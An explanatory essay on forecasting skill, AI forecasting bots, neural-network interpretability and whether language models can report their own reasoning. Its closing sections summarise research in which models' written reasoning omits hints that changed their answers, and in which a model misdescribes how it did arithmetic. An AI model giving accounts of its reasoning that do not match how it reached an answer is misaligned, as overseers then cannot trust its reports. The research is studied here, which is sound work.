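A forecaster can improve her Brier score by correcting bias, reducing noise or gaining information. If she always says 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7, correcting that bias lowers her expected score from 0.22 to 0.21. If she instead wavers equally between 0.6 and 0.8, removing the noise gives the same improvement. She needs more information to get below 0.21. Suppose half of the events she rates at 0.7 have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.5. If she learns to tell them apart, her expected score falls to 0.17, the average of 0.09 for the first group and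 0.25 for the second.

In a 2021 analysis of the tournament, Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers broke down the sources of these improvements. They treated each forecast as the product of an unobserved signal, and estimated the signals' bias (how far off they were on average), their noise (how much they varied for reasons unrelated to the outcome), and how closely they tracked the outcome. Noise reduction accounted for a large part of the gains from training, from teamwork and from picking out the best forecasters. The training result was surprising because the training's designers had meant it to correct biases.

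This makes sense if training mainly gave people a common starting point. Two forecasters who begin by asking how often such treaties get signed will differ less than two who begin with whatever they read that morning. The hour of reading would then have removed some noise from volunteers' forecasts, as Goldberg's formulas did from clinicians' ratings. However, the analysis depends on a statistical model in which noise includes both day-to-day wavering and any stable habit that sets a forecaster apart from others and is unrelated to the outcome.

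### What forecasters write down

Forecasters in the project often wrote a few lines explaining a forecast. Those with training could label which of its principles they had used, and did so for 69% of their explanations. Kokotajlo reports that only one principle, using comparison classes, was associated with significantly better forecasts. This means asking how often similar events have happened before. A superforecaster he interviewed also thought it was perhaps the most important part of the training.

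Other researchers have used computers to analyse forecasters' written explanations. In a 2022 study, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues found that top forecasters referred to comparison classes more often and were more likely to set out conflicting considerations and try to reconcile them. Training and teamwork made people's explanations more like those of superforecasters. Shi Zong, Alan Ritter and Eduard Hovy showed in 2020 that a program could predict who was a skilled forecaster from the language of their explanations alone.

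Citing a comparison class and writing "on the other hand" more often may not make someone a better forecaster. Skilled people may write this way because they have spent longer on the question, and a beginner who copies the phrases won't have done the same work. Comparison classes may also be easiest to find for events that are easy to predict. The principles forecasters say they used are weak evidence of what they did, because a forecaster who has just read a list of good principles may pick the one that best fits an answer she reached some other way. The randomised trial avoids these problems, but it tested the whole module, so it doesn't show which part worked.

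As Ryle would have expected, readers need judgement to apply the commandments that Tetlock gives at the end of his book *Superforecasting*. Three of them are about striking the right balance, one between the comparison class and the details of the case, one between overreacting and underreacting to news, and one between too much confidence and too little. None of the three is specific enough to show where the balance lies in a particular case. Another commandment is to practise and keep score, and the last is not to treat the commandments as commandments.

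Forecasters may also know more than they can explain. Superforecasters' probabilities became less accurate when researchers rounded them. Kokotajlo first reported that they were rounded to the nearest 5%, but later noted that it may have been 10%. Either way, a difference like the one between 67% and 70% carried some information, though few people could give a reason for choosing one over the other.

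### When a neat model goes wrong

Forecasters often break a question into parts, estimate the probability of each and multiply. In *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024), Molly Hickman warns against trusting the result too much and gives one of her own forecasts as an example. In September 2022 she estimated the chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might lose the post, such as death, retirement or a coup, gave each a small probability and calculated the chance that none would happen. She got 72%, while the average forecaster on the platform she used said 94%. Xi kept the post, so her squared error was 0.078 and the crowd's was 0.004.

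Her arithmetic was correct, but a person can always think of another way for someone to lose a job, and nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Thirty-three independent dangers of 1% each would lower the answer to 72%. She had also treated the dangers as independent, even though a man who has retired can't then be deposed.

Two sensible models can also give very different answers. When Hickman's forecasting group, Samotsvety, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, she got 16.1% by multiplying her estimates for the six steps in a published breakdown, but 1.7% using a colleague's breakdown into motive, means and opportunity. She recommends averaging several models, with more weight on those that make more sense, and then relying on intuition for the final answer. If the model gives 10% and that feels too high, she would listen to the feeling. This resembles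 the cluster thinking that Karnofsky preferred for final decisions.

Hickman doesn't compare forecasts made with and without this last step, and her other stories show that intuition can be wrong too. Marc Koehler, a former American diplomat who had worked on China for years, became a superforecaster but did badly on questions about China, where he found it harder to notice that events contradicted his picture of the country. In early 2023, after Myanmar's junta published election rules, forecasters on one platform took less than a month to raise their estimate of the chance of an election that year from 35% to 58%, but by December the estimate was near zero.

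Her warning applies to chains of guesses more than to formulas built from data. In Tetlock's earlier tournament, which ran from 1987 to 2003, every group of experts did worse than simple methods such as assuming a recent trend would continue. A trend comes from records of what happened, whereas Hickman made up each number in her model of Xi's career, and multiplying them only made her guesses look more rigorous.

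### Predicting one person's verdicts

A group can sometimes reproduce a person's judgements without learning how she makes them. *Part 2* of the organisers' write-up on amplifying generalist research describes a trial of this. The organisers asked people to predict the verdicts of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher who was known for checking the claims in popular books. A generalist researcher judges claims in fields where she isn't a specialist.

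1. Van Nostrand picked ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution, such as that Britain's legal climate favoured industry more than continental Europe's, and added an overall question about the book's reliability. She spent three minutes on each to record a first impression.
2. Nineteen forecasters, recruited through a mailing list and forecasting platforms, predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They earned more the further they outdid the group's average prediction.
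3. She drew claims at random and researched eight of them in six hours. As the forecasters did not know which ones she would draw, they had a reason to work on all of them.

The average of their predictions had a log score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's first impressions scored about −4, which is like giving it a 5% chance. A second group, recruited from an online service that pays people to do small tasks, did no better than those first impressions.

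Counting the value of everyone's time, a prediction from the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking Van Nostrand. The organisers calculated that spending on the forecasters yielded about 73% as much information as spending the same amount on her. Most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question, though, so a smaller group might have been good value. The method could also cover far more claims than she had time for, because forecasters will work on a hundred questions if any of them might be the one she checks.

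The organisers call this an exploration rather than an experiment. They added the second group after the first had finished, and its members worked under several disadvantages. The two groups' 95% intervals overlapped for most of the period. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources, with their opinions removed, before she reached her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the answers they were trying to predict.

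It is also unclear whether the forecasters studied how Van Nostrand judges claims, or researched the claims themselves and assumed that a careful person would reach the same answer. Only the first approach would show that outsiders can reproduce one person's judgement. To tell the two apart, the organisers would need claims on which her judgement predictably differs from what the evidence suggests.

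If the researcher is wrong, forecasts that accurately predict her estimates reproduce her error. The organisers treated her final estimate as the truth when they scored predictions, so a forecaster who knew that she relied on a bad source would have earned the most by predicting her mistake. They checked her consistency by having her research two claims for another three hours and reread her notes on the others a week later, but she could have been consistently wrong. They suggest also asking forecasters for their own opinions, because someone who predicts her accurately but disagrees with her probably knows something she doesn't.

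The foundation could use this method on its grant-maker, and one reader of the write-up asked for such a trial. Outsiders would predict her ratings for a hundred proposals, and she would rate ten of them, chosen at random. The trial could run into a problem the organisers describe. If an investor turns down 99 companies in 100, a crowd that always predicts "no" will be right 99% of the time but miss the only investment worth making.

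### AI forecasters

Since 2024, AI systems have improved from clearly losing to the best human forecasters to scoring about as well as they do. Most of these systems combine a large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text, with a program that guides it through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes asking one such system, built by the company FutureSearch, whether Americans would catch half as many respiratory infections by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subsidiary agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

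The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots can't copy them. To compare the two groups, it combines the forecasts of the leading bots (ten of them in the two 2026 seasons). A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the bots lost.

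| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result came from 99 questions and had a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so either side could be the better forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer difference was not significant either, although professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking. In another competition, the Metaculus Cup, AI systems came first, second and fifth in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

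ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* had made the same claim for a single system the year before. But the superforecasters had last taken part in July 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This is a fair objection, given how much teams helped in the original tournament.

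Similar scores don't show that the machines forecast as people do, though some human skill certainly goes into them. Metaculus gives all of its own bots nearly the same prompt, in which the model is a professional forecaster at a job interview. It must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. A human trainee could use the same page of advice. Yet the average scores of the top 12 of these bots ranged from 5.9 to 11.3, depending mostly on the underlying model. So the written advice can't be the whole skill, just as it wasn't for the volunteers.

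Bots also take in human judgement through market prices. Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction platforms, and the forecasters see the platform's recent probability for each. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how much this helps. He used the benchmark's own index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better:

- The benchmark's basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.
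- A forecaster who simply submitted the price would have scored 70.9.
- Superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, from Cassi AI, scored about one point more.

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, so almost all of the basic models' apparent skill on these questions came from the people who had set the price. This doesn't explain Cassi's result, because Cassi improved on the price. The superforecasters did too, but neither improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested. The comparison with people is made fairer by the fact that the superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

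Developers can also train a model on questions that have already been resolved, adjusting it towards the answers that turned out to be correct. This gives it far more practice with feedback than Kahneman and Klein's experts could get. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), in its review of earlier work, says that such training on questions from the market Polymarket narrowed the gap with superforecasters but did not close it. Developers can also wipe a bot's memory and re-run it on a past question to see whether different instructions would have helped, whereas a human forecaster cannot forget the outcome and try again. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that news of the outcome can leak into the bot's research and make the bot look better than it is.

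Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI systems forecast well in a different way from people. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he writes that their judgement is generally worse than people's because they lack the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) likewise describes search as arguably the most important part of a good forecasting system.

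The pattern of results gives some support to his view. In the spring tournament, the professionals beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so the averages were close. Two groups that reasoned alike from the same facts would be less likely to differ in this way. AI systems have also had trouble with questions that people find natural. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved.

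So far, the machines seem to have matched the accuracy of good forecasters by combining human advice and market prices set by people with much more research than a person could do. This did not require anyone to find out how a superforecaster decides between 67% and 70%. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Withholding the market price from both the machines and the superforecasters would make it much clearer how much each can work out alone.

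## How the opacity of a neural network compares with an expert's

The colleague's formula has two weights, and he can say what each one means. A neural network also computes its answers from weights, but it may have billions, and none is labelled. Engineers can still read, change and copy every weight, which nobody can do with whatever guides the grant-maker's ratings.

### Learning from examples

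A network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds up the results. It then applies a simple operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero, and passes the answer to the next layer. Engineers do not choose the weights by hand. They run a training program that repeats four steps:

1. It gives the network an example and computes the network's answer.
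2. It measures how far this is from the right answer.
3. It works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller.
4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller.

Suppose a single unit is trained to predict the grant-maker's ratings, starting with weights of 0.5 for the idea and 0.5 for the team. For a proposal that scores 8 for its idea and 5 for its team, it predicts 6.5, but she gave it 5. Both weights should come down, the idea's slightly more, because the idea's score contributed more to the error. A small step takes them to 0.476 and 0.485, and the prediction falls to 6.23. After many passes through her two hundred ratings, the weights would be much the same as those in the colleague's regression.

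More units let a network express rules that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose another unit subtracts the idea's score from 4 and replaces a negative result with zero. The unit outputs zero for most proposals, but 2 for an idea that scores 2. If the next layer multiplies this output by −3, the proposal loses six points, so a bad idea leads to a low rating however good the team is. Training can find such a rule even if the grant-maker has never mentioned it, as long as her ratings follow it and she has rated enough proposals with bad ideas.

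The need for specialists to state their rules held back expert systems. Machine learning avoids this problem because it needs only examples of what specialists did, or of what turned out to be right. A large language model learns from text in the same way, with the next word as the right answer.

Learning from examples can also produce the wrong rule. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A network trained on them might label every orange object a basketball, and it would still score well on new photographs from the same collection.

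### An assistant trained on other people's conversations

The best-known field test of whether a network can learn unstated skill and pass it on comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied agents who answer technical questions by chat for a large company that sells business software. A chat takes about 40 minutes, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. The best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution. They also have skills that are hard to write down, such as knowing when to ask a question and how to calm an angry customer.

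An AI firm further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on past chats labelled with how long they took and whether the agent solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The resulting assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents were free to ignore both.

The data cover 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the assistant. They got it at different times, partly because only two people were available to train them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare how an agent's results changed after she got the assistant with how results changed over the same months among agents without it. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, or 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Managers decided who got it first, which could bias the comparison. A pilot that assigned about 50 agents at random gave similar results, but the researchers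 had no data on its control group and used all the other agents instead.

Less skilled and less experienced agents gained the most, solving 30% more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

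Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the practices of the best agents to the others. Several of their findings fit this reading:

- Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more.
- Less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones.
- When the software broke down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, so they had learned something.
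- Gains were largest for moderately rare problems, where an agent had little experience of her own but the assistant had enough examples. If the assistant had only saved typing, it should have helped as much with common problems.

But novices would also gain more than experts from the links to documents and from fluent, ready-made English. Some 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines, and their English did improve. The AI firm had also trained the assistant separately to show empathy and avoid unprofessional language. If the best agents' skill at diagnosis had spread, the share of problems solved should probably have risen too. It rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be chance, and customers were no more satisfied than before. Most of the gain came from finishing chats faster and handling more of them at once. (Better diagnosis saves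 time as well, so this doesn't rule it out.)

*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a later field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, reports that an assistant can improve the interaction with customers without getting their problems solved more often, and that it can disrupt the work of top performers. Together, the two studies make it plausible that assistants spread good wording and pace, but the evidence that they spread skill at diagnosis is weaker. To test this directly, researchers could give some agents an assistant trained only on chats by average performers and see whether those agents gained less.

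If the best agents' practices did spread, they spread without anyone describing them. But the top agents followed the suggestions more and more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that with fewer original replies from the best agents, later versions of the model may be worse at solving new problems.

### What it means to call a network opaque

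Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how odd it is to call a network opaque. Researchers know every weight exactly, can change any number at any point in the calculation, and can repeat any run. A chatbot may still answer the same question differently each time, mainly because the program around the network chooses its words partly at random. Researchers are like a biologist who knows the precise reactions in every cell of a body, yet they cannot say how the network does what it does. Outsiders often have much less access, because companies usually keep the weights of their strongest models secret.

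Lipton separates two things that people ask for when they want to understand a model. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works. He divides it into three levels:

- A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. The colleague can do this with his formula in his head. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so a person who did one multiplication a second would need about 5,500 years to produce one word.
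- It is decomposable if every input, weight and step has a meaning of its own, as "0.6 for the team" does.
- Its training is transparent if people can prove that it will arrive at a single solution. They can do this for linear models, but not for modern networks.

By this standard, a formula with ten thousand cues can be less transparent than a small network. Even a short formula can mislead. Lipton points out that in a formula for flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes signs of old age or a weak immune system.

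People also ask for explanations after the fact, such as a sentence, a picture with the important parts highlighted, or a similar past case. These may be useful without showing how the model reached its answer. Lipton argues that humans offer only this kind of explanation. In his view, they have none of the three forms of transparency, and the way they explain a decision may be separate from the way they made it. The study by Morris and colleagues suggests that this is too pessimistic about some simple choices. But being able to talk doesn't make an expert transparent, and the fair comparison is between her explanations and whatever researchers can find inside a network.

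### Looking for causes inside a network

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it. Much of this work follows three steps:

1. **Find features.** A feature is a variable that the network uses, such as whether a sentence is in French. Features rarely match single units, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore record the activity of many units and train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each pattern of activity from a few entries in a long list. They look at which inputs activate an entry most strongly and give it a name.
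2. **Trace a circuit.** Researchers look for a small part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and work out how each piece affects the next.
3. **Intervene.** They change a feature partway through a calculation and let the rest run. If the network really uses that feature, removing it should make performance worse, and inserting it where it doesn't belong should cause a predictable mistake.

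The third step separates a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. Hoffman could only compare a judge's answers with his formula's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require the intermediate results of an explanation to match the network's own, layer by layer, which researchers can check. Nobody can do this with the grant-maker. Her colleague can send her the same idea under two sets of names, but he can't remove her impression of the team halfway through her reading and see what rating she would have given.

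In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb trained LeNet, a classic image network, to read handwritten digits, which it did with over 99% accuracy. Using 1,024 images, they measured how strongly each unit's activity counted as evidence for each digit. The method multiplies the probability of each image by e raised to the unit's activity on that image. The strength of the evidence is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which this changes the odds of the digit. Suppose there are four equally likely images, two of them 3s, and a unit's activity is 2 for each 3 and 0 for the others. The odds of a 3 then go from 1 to e², about 7.4, so the strength is 1. One unit they report has a strength of 2.36 for the digit 3, which multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112.

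To test whether these strengths described causes, they changed the activity of 20 units in one layer and let the network finish. First, they took images of a given digit and reversed the activity of the units that counted most strongly against it, so that those units pushed the answer away from it. For every digit except 1, the network then gave a different digit every time. This is fairly weak evidence, because a large change to any 20 units might make a network misclassify an image. In a harder test, they took images of other digits and tried to make the network give one particular digit by changing the units most relevant to it. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. Choosing at random among the nine wrong answers would have worked 11% of the time, so for those seven digits the strengths identified something that the network uses. The method gave less control for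 3, 4 and 9.

Networks now do far more than read digits, and explanations of large language models cover much less of their behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that its method for tracing circuits gave its researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a fraction of the computation. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, so the figure doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of the model's behaviour. Hornischer and Leitgeb quote the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote in the same year that there were not yet "any broad and reliable techniques" for listing an AI system's goals and beliefs.

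Features are also harder to name when people have no concept for them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, they could detect concepts that chess players use, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. The deeper layers may rely on concepts that no player has a name for, or they may hold the familiar ones in a form that the test did not detect.

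### Whether a full explanation is possible

Some researchers argue that the difficulty is one of principle, so better methods won't remove it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) make the most precise argument for this in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They consider the basic task of finding the smallest part of a network that gives the same output as the whole, either for one input or for all of them. A network with 300 units has more possible parts than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could try them all.

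A clever method might avoid trying them all, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding the smallest part is NP-hard. A method that was always fast would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. One of these problems asks whether a party includes a group of, say, three guests who all know one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn any guest list into a network with one unit for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two extra units. The network contains a working part of eight units (three guests, three pairs and the two extras) exactly when the party includes such a group. A fast method for finding the smallest part would therefore also answer the question about the party quickly.

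They also prove that no fast method can guarantee to get as close as one likes to the size of the smallest part, or always to stay within a fixed number of units of it. But the proofs concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may have a structure that makes the search easier. The results also do not rule out a fast method that always finds a part no more than twice the minimum size, which would be good enough for many purposes. Adolfi and colleagues call their work preliminary and recommend looking for methods that use what is known about a network's structure. They add that the study of brains faces similar barriers, so their result gives no reason to think that an expert is easier to explain.

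Ayonrinde and Jaburi raise a different possibility, that a network may use "alien concepts", which matter to its answers but which no person could understand, however good the explanation. They think interpretability depends on the important parts of the network containing few or no such concepts. They conjecture that this condition holds but give no argument for it. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question, because a feature that nobody has managed to name may be alien or may just need more work.

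The boldest claim comes from Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. (LLMs are large language models.) His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a large language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of rules that people can read and that describes what the model does with every input.
3. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
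4. Experience has shown that expert systems are weaker than large language models.
5. So the rules cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

The argument uses "expert system" in two senses. In the third step it means any set of readable rules, but in the fourth it means the programs that engineers built, mostly from interviews with specialists. The failure of those programs shows that specialists could not state enough rules, but not whether enough rules exist. The soybean study is a small counterexample, because the rules that a program derived from diagnosed plants did much better than those from the interview. "Rules that people can read" is also ambiguous. The network's arithmetic is a complete set of rules, and a person could follow any single step. If Cheng means rules that a person could understand as a whole, the third step needs a separate argument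 that no such set could match the model.

Even if the argument worked, it would show only that rules cannot cover all of a model's abilities. Cheng's conclusion that the valuable abilities are exactly the ones rules cannot cover doesn't follow. He also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a model can't explain itself. But Gödel proved that certain formal systems cannot prove every truth about arithmetic, which doesn't prevent a system from describing itself. Programmers have long written programs that print their own complete code.

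Cheng's most plausible point is that language is discrete while a network's calculation is continuous, so any description in words loses something. Computers actually store each weight with a limited number of digits, but there are so many weights that a short description will still leave things out. Every useful explanation leaves things out, including a map or a law of physics. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are valuable, both for science and for finding dangerous blind spots. People who want to know why a network rejected one loan application need much less than a complete account of the network.

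### The expert and the network side by side

| | Expert | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Access to internals | Nobody can read the steps of her judgement from her brain | Anyone with the file can read every weight and intermediate result |
| Intervention | Others can change what she sees, but not a single step of her thinking | Researchers can change any number partway through and run the rest |
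| Repeatability | She remembers earlier cases and has good and bad days | The same input and settings give the same output |
| Exact copying | Impossible; formulas and pupils only approximate her | Easy; a copy of the file behaves identically |
| Shared concepts | She shares most of hers with colleagues, even if she can't say how she combines them | Some match people's concepts, and others have no known equivalent |
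| Ability to answer questions | She can answer, most reliably about specific features of recent cases | A digit reader cannot; a language model can, but its answer may not describe its calculation |

The network has the advantage in the first four rows, and the expert in the fifth. The fourth row matters most to anyone who wants to reproduce good judgement, because an engineer can copy a network perfectly without understanding how it works, but nobody can copy the grant-maker, however well they understand her.

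The foundation can also predict a network's output on a proposal by running a second copy of the network on it. It can't copy the grant-maker, so to find out her judgement it has to ask her or rely on a formula that is sometimes wrong.

But averaging copies of one network, run with the same settings, achieves nothing, because they all make the same errors on the same patients. A second expert is more useful here because experts make different errors, which is why averaging helped with Goldberg's 29 clinicians. Copying a network also doesn't teach anybody to judge a team, and neither did the colleague's formula.

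### From AlphaZero to four grandmasters

People can sometimes learn things from a neural network that nobody taught it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a chess program that became much stronger than any human by playing against itself. Because it never studied human games, it may have found ideas that people have missed.

The researchers looked for these ideas in the network's internal activity:

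1. They represented a concept as a direction in that activity, which works like a set of weights on the units. A direction stands for a concept if positions with the concept always score higher along it than positions without. As *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes, they found such directions by convex optimisation, a kind of mathematical search that can't get stuck on a second-best answer.
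2. They kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples. They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
3. They dropped concepts that human games already contained.
4. They turned the remaining concepts into puzzles. Grandmasters solved some of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

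The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. All four did better on the later puzzles than on the first ones.

Four people is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of improving by luck, all four would improve one time in 16. They may also have got used to AlphaZero's general style without learning any particular concept. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would help to show whether the concepts themselves made the difference. Because the researchers kept only concepts that they had already taught to a network, the result is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

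The grandmasters learned from examples, much as an apprentice does, without names or definitions for the concepts. Researchers used interpretability methods to choose the examples. AlphaZero's games contain so many positions that a player who studied them at random would seldom see the same unfamiliar idea twice in a row. The researchers used a direction in the network's activity to group positions by an idea they could not have described, and the grandmasters had to work out what the positions had in common.

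## Whether language models can explain their own decisions

Unlike AlphaZero, which cannot explain its chess moves, a language model can produce an explanation of its decisions on request. But it learned to do so from text in which people explain themselves, so the explanation may sound right and still have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They traced what happened inside the model when it added 36 and 59, and found two routes running side by side:

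- One route estimates the size of the answer. It adds rough values, such as something near 40 and something near 60, and arrives at about 92.
- The other route works out only the last digit. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method, in which 6 and 9 make 15, the 1 carries over, and 3, 5 and 1 make 9.

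Other models also seem to use unfamiliar methods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined the inner workings of three mid-sized models and found that the models represent numbers as points along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. They propose that the models add by turning the helix, much as people add hours on a clock face.

Claude's explanation correctly proves that the answer is 95, but it misdescribes how Claude calculated it. It is also what a stranger would have guessed, like the reasons shoppers gave for choosing identical stockings. It is unclear whether to call this confabulation, because a model may not be capable of sincerity. The mismatch probably arose because Claude learned to add and to describe addition as two separate skills. Its training rewarded correct sums and explanations that resembled human ones, but didn't require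 the explanations to match the calculations.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often read it as a record of how the model decided. Researchers test whether that record is accurate by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

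Miles Turpin and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2023, before companies began training models specifically to reason. In one test, they showed the models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and gave other reasons for their choice. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned it 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may differ for current models.

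Nobody asked the models what had influenced them, so these low rates don't show that the models were unable to report the hint. A higher rate wouldn't be good evidence of introspection either, because the hint is part of the question and a model can mention it just from reading the question.

Another test is to change the model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it had not depended on the written steps.

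### Four criteria for introspection

A true report may still be a lucky guess or a memorised sentence. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets out four criteria that a model's description of its own internal state must meet to count as introspective:

1. **Accuracy.** The description is true.
2. **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, and would have been different if the state had been different.
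3. **Internality.** This dependence runs inside the network. If the model could have worked out its state by reading what it had already written, the description doesn't count.
4. **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and only then produce "love". The answer is correct, but the model had registered nothing about itself before it got to that word.

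Claude's explanation of its addition fails the first criterion. A model that describes itself as a language model meets the first but may fail the second, because it could have learned to say that in training.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that a report be accurate and that the internal state help to cause it. They reject an account by Gemini, Google's model, of how it wrote a poem about elephants, which included reading the poem aloud several times. But they accept its report about temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Gemini correctly estimated that its temperature was low because its recent answers had been consistent and unsurprising. The temperature had affected those answers, so it helped to cause the estimate. But anyone else who read the answers could have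 made the same estimate, so the report fails Lindsey's third criterion.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report the weights behind their choices. The researchers used 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every option had scores on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth might prefer smaller flats with lower ceilings.

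They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training examples contained the choices but never the weights. After training, the researchers had the models make new choices and inferred weights from them, much as the grant-maker's colleague did from her ratings. These inferred weights correlated with the random ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had learned the preferences. In separate conversations, where the earlier choices were not visible, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

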